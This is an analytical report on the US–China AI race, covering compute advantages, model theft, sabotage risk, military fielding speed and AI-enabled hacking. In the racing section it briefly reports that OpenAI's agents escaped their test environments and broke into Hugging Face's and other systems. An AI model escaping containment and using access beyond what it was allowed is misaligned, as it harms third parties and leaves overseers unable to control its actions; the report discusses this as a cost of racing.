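If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its compute, progress doubles. Without the extra compute, progress rises by only 46% (2^0.55 = 1.46). Tadepalli concludes that AI itself explains less than half of Anthropic's speed-up. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli is referring to the compute used for experiments.

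This weakens the forecasts and strengthens the American position. A Chinese laboratory with equally good AI researchers but no additional chips would get the 46%, not the doubling. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, from the research group Forethought, relies on this point most heavily. He estimates that America has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because experiments are hard to run in parallel, he thinks the American laboratory's research is only about 1.9 times as fast.

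Parrack argues that the US could therefore slow its research and still match China's. Suppose the US has nine units of compute, and China has one and spends half of it on research. The US could match that with half a unit and have 8.5 left for other uses, 17 times as much as China's remaining half. The calculation treats each country's chips as a single pool, although competing American companies own theirs separately.

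Theft could remove a lead in models overnight. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon builds a superhuman AI researcher, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the model itself. Parrack adds that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. With a ninth of the chips, China could run only about a ninth as many copies of a stolen model, which would make it much less useful. Still, the possibility of theft makes it risky to rely on a lead in models.

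Rivals may also react. Bauschard (*The Race to What?*, 2026) asks how China would respond if the US obtained an overwhelming advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it saw the rival nearing such an advantage, starting with cyberattacks and perhaps going on to bomb data centres. If they are right, the months just before a decisive lead would be the most dangerous.

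Racing can slow a developer down even when nobody retaliates. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and others. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have since set OpenAI back by weeks to months. That is a large part of the American lead. Anthropic argues that a larger lead would make caution easier, but a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose. Anthropic's chief executive supported doing so in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up (Amodei 2026).

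RAND researchers think the uncertainty should guide American policy. They recommend paying now to keep options open, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. That includes paying for ways to see what AI systems at home and abroad can do, and for technology to verify a possible agreement.

### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Inventing a weapon first has often mattered less than using it well. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916. In 1940 Germany defeated France with fewer and mostly lighter tanks than the French had, because it massed them and put radios in nearly all of them.

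For AI, the lead that matters to soldiers can be written as

lead in the field = lead in models + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

If the US is six months ahead but takes 24 months to get a model into service while China takes 12, China's forces will have an equivalent model six months before US forces do. If both take 24 months, the US keeps its six-month lead.

The US military buys most equipment slowly. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found that major weapons programmes expect to take almost 12 years to deliver even a first version. The military can adopt software faster. Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images, began in April 2017 and was in use in the Middle East by the end of that year. Learning to use it well took longer. After about four years of exercises, an army corps found that some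 20 people with Maven could do targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to a 2024 study by CSET at Georgetown.

Software isn't always the obstacle. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other systems within two years, under a programme called Replicator, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

Washington now wants to match the pace of AI companies. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary signed a memorandum that ordered an "AI-first" force and told officials to make the latest models available within 30 days of public release. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, criticises the memorandum for assuming an arms race when nobody outside the laboratories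 can measure who is ahead. The 30-day target also covers only access to a model, and officers still have to connect it to classified data, test it and learn when not to trust it.

China's armed forces buy AI widely. CSET counted 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024 for AI-related military contracts, which were awarded to 1,560 organisations. Reuters reported that in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the state arms maker Norinco showed a vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI and could drive itself at 50 km/h on support missions. Anthropic says that the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking, and that a government could field a new capability in "weeks, not years".

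An army may be able to deploy software within weeks on computers it already has, but a drone swarm takes longer because it needs factories, radios that work under jamming, and trained crews. Contract notices and a single vehicle don't show how many units have working systems. Chinese military writers worry about a lack of realistic combat data, and China last fought a major war in 1979. American forces have had far more practice, which may help them more than a better model.

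A lead of a few months matters most in hacking, because a model that finds software flaws can be used the day it is finished. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 so that they could repair their own software first. Firefox's makers fixed more security flaws that month than in all of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a roughly similar general level in October, though its hacking skills were deliberately limited.

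That gave American defenders about six months before a comparable Chinese model appeared. Six months is long enough for browsers, which update automatically, but much too short for hospitals, power stations and water companies, many of which run equipment that nobody has updated for years. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Chinese hackers could have had the same six months to use those flaws.
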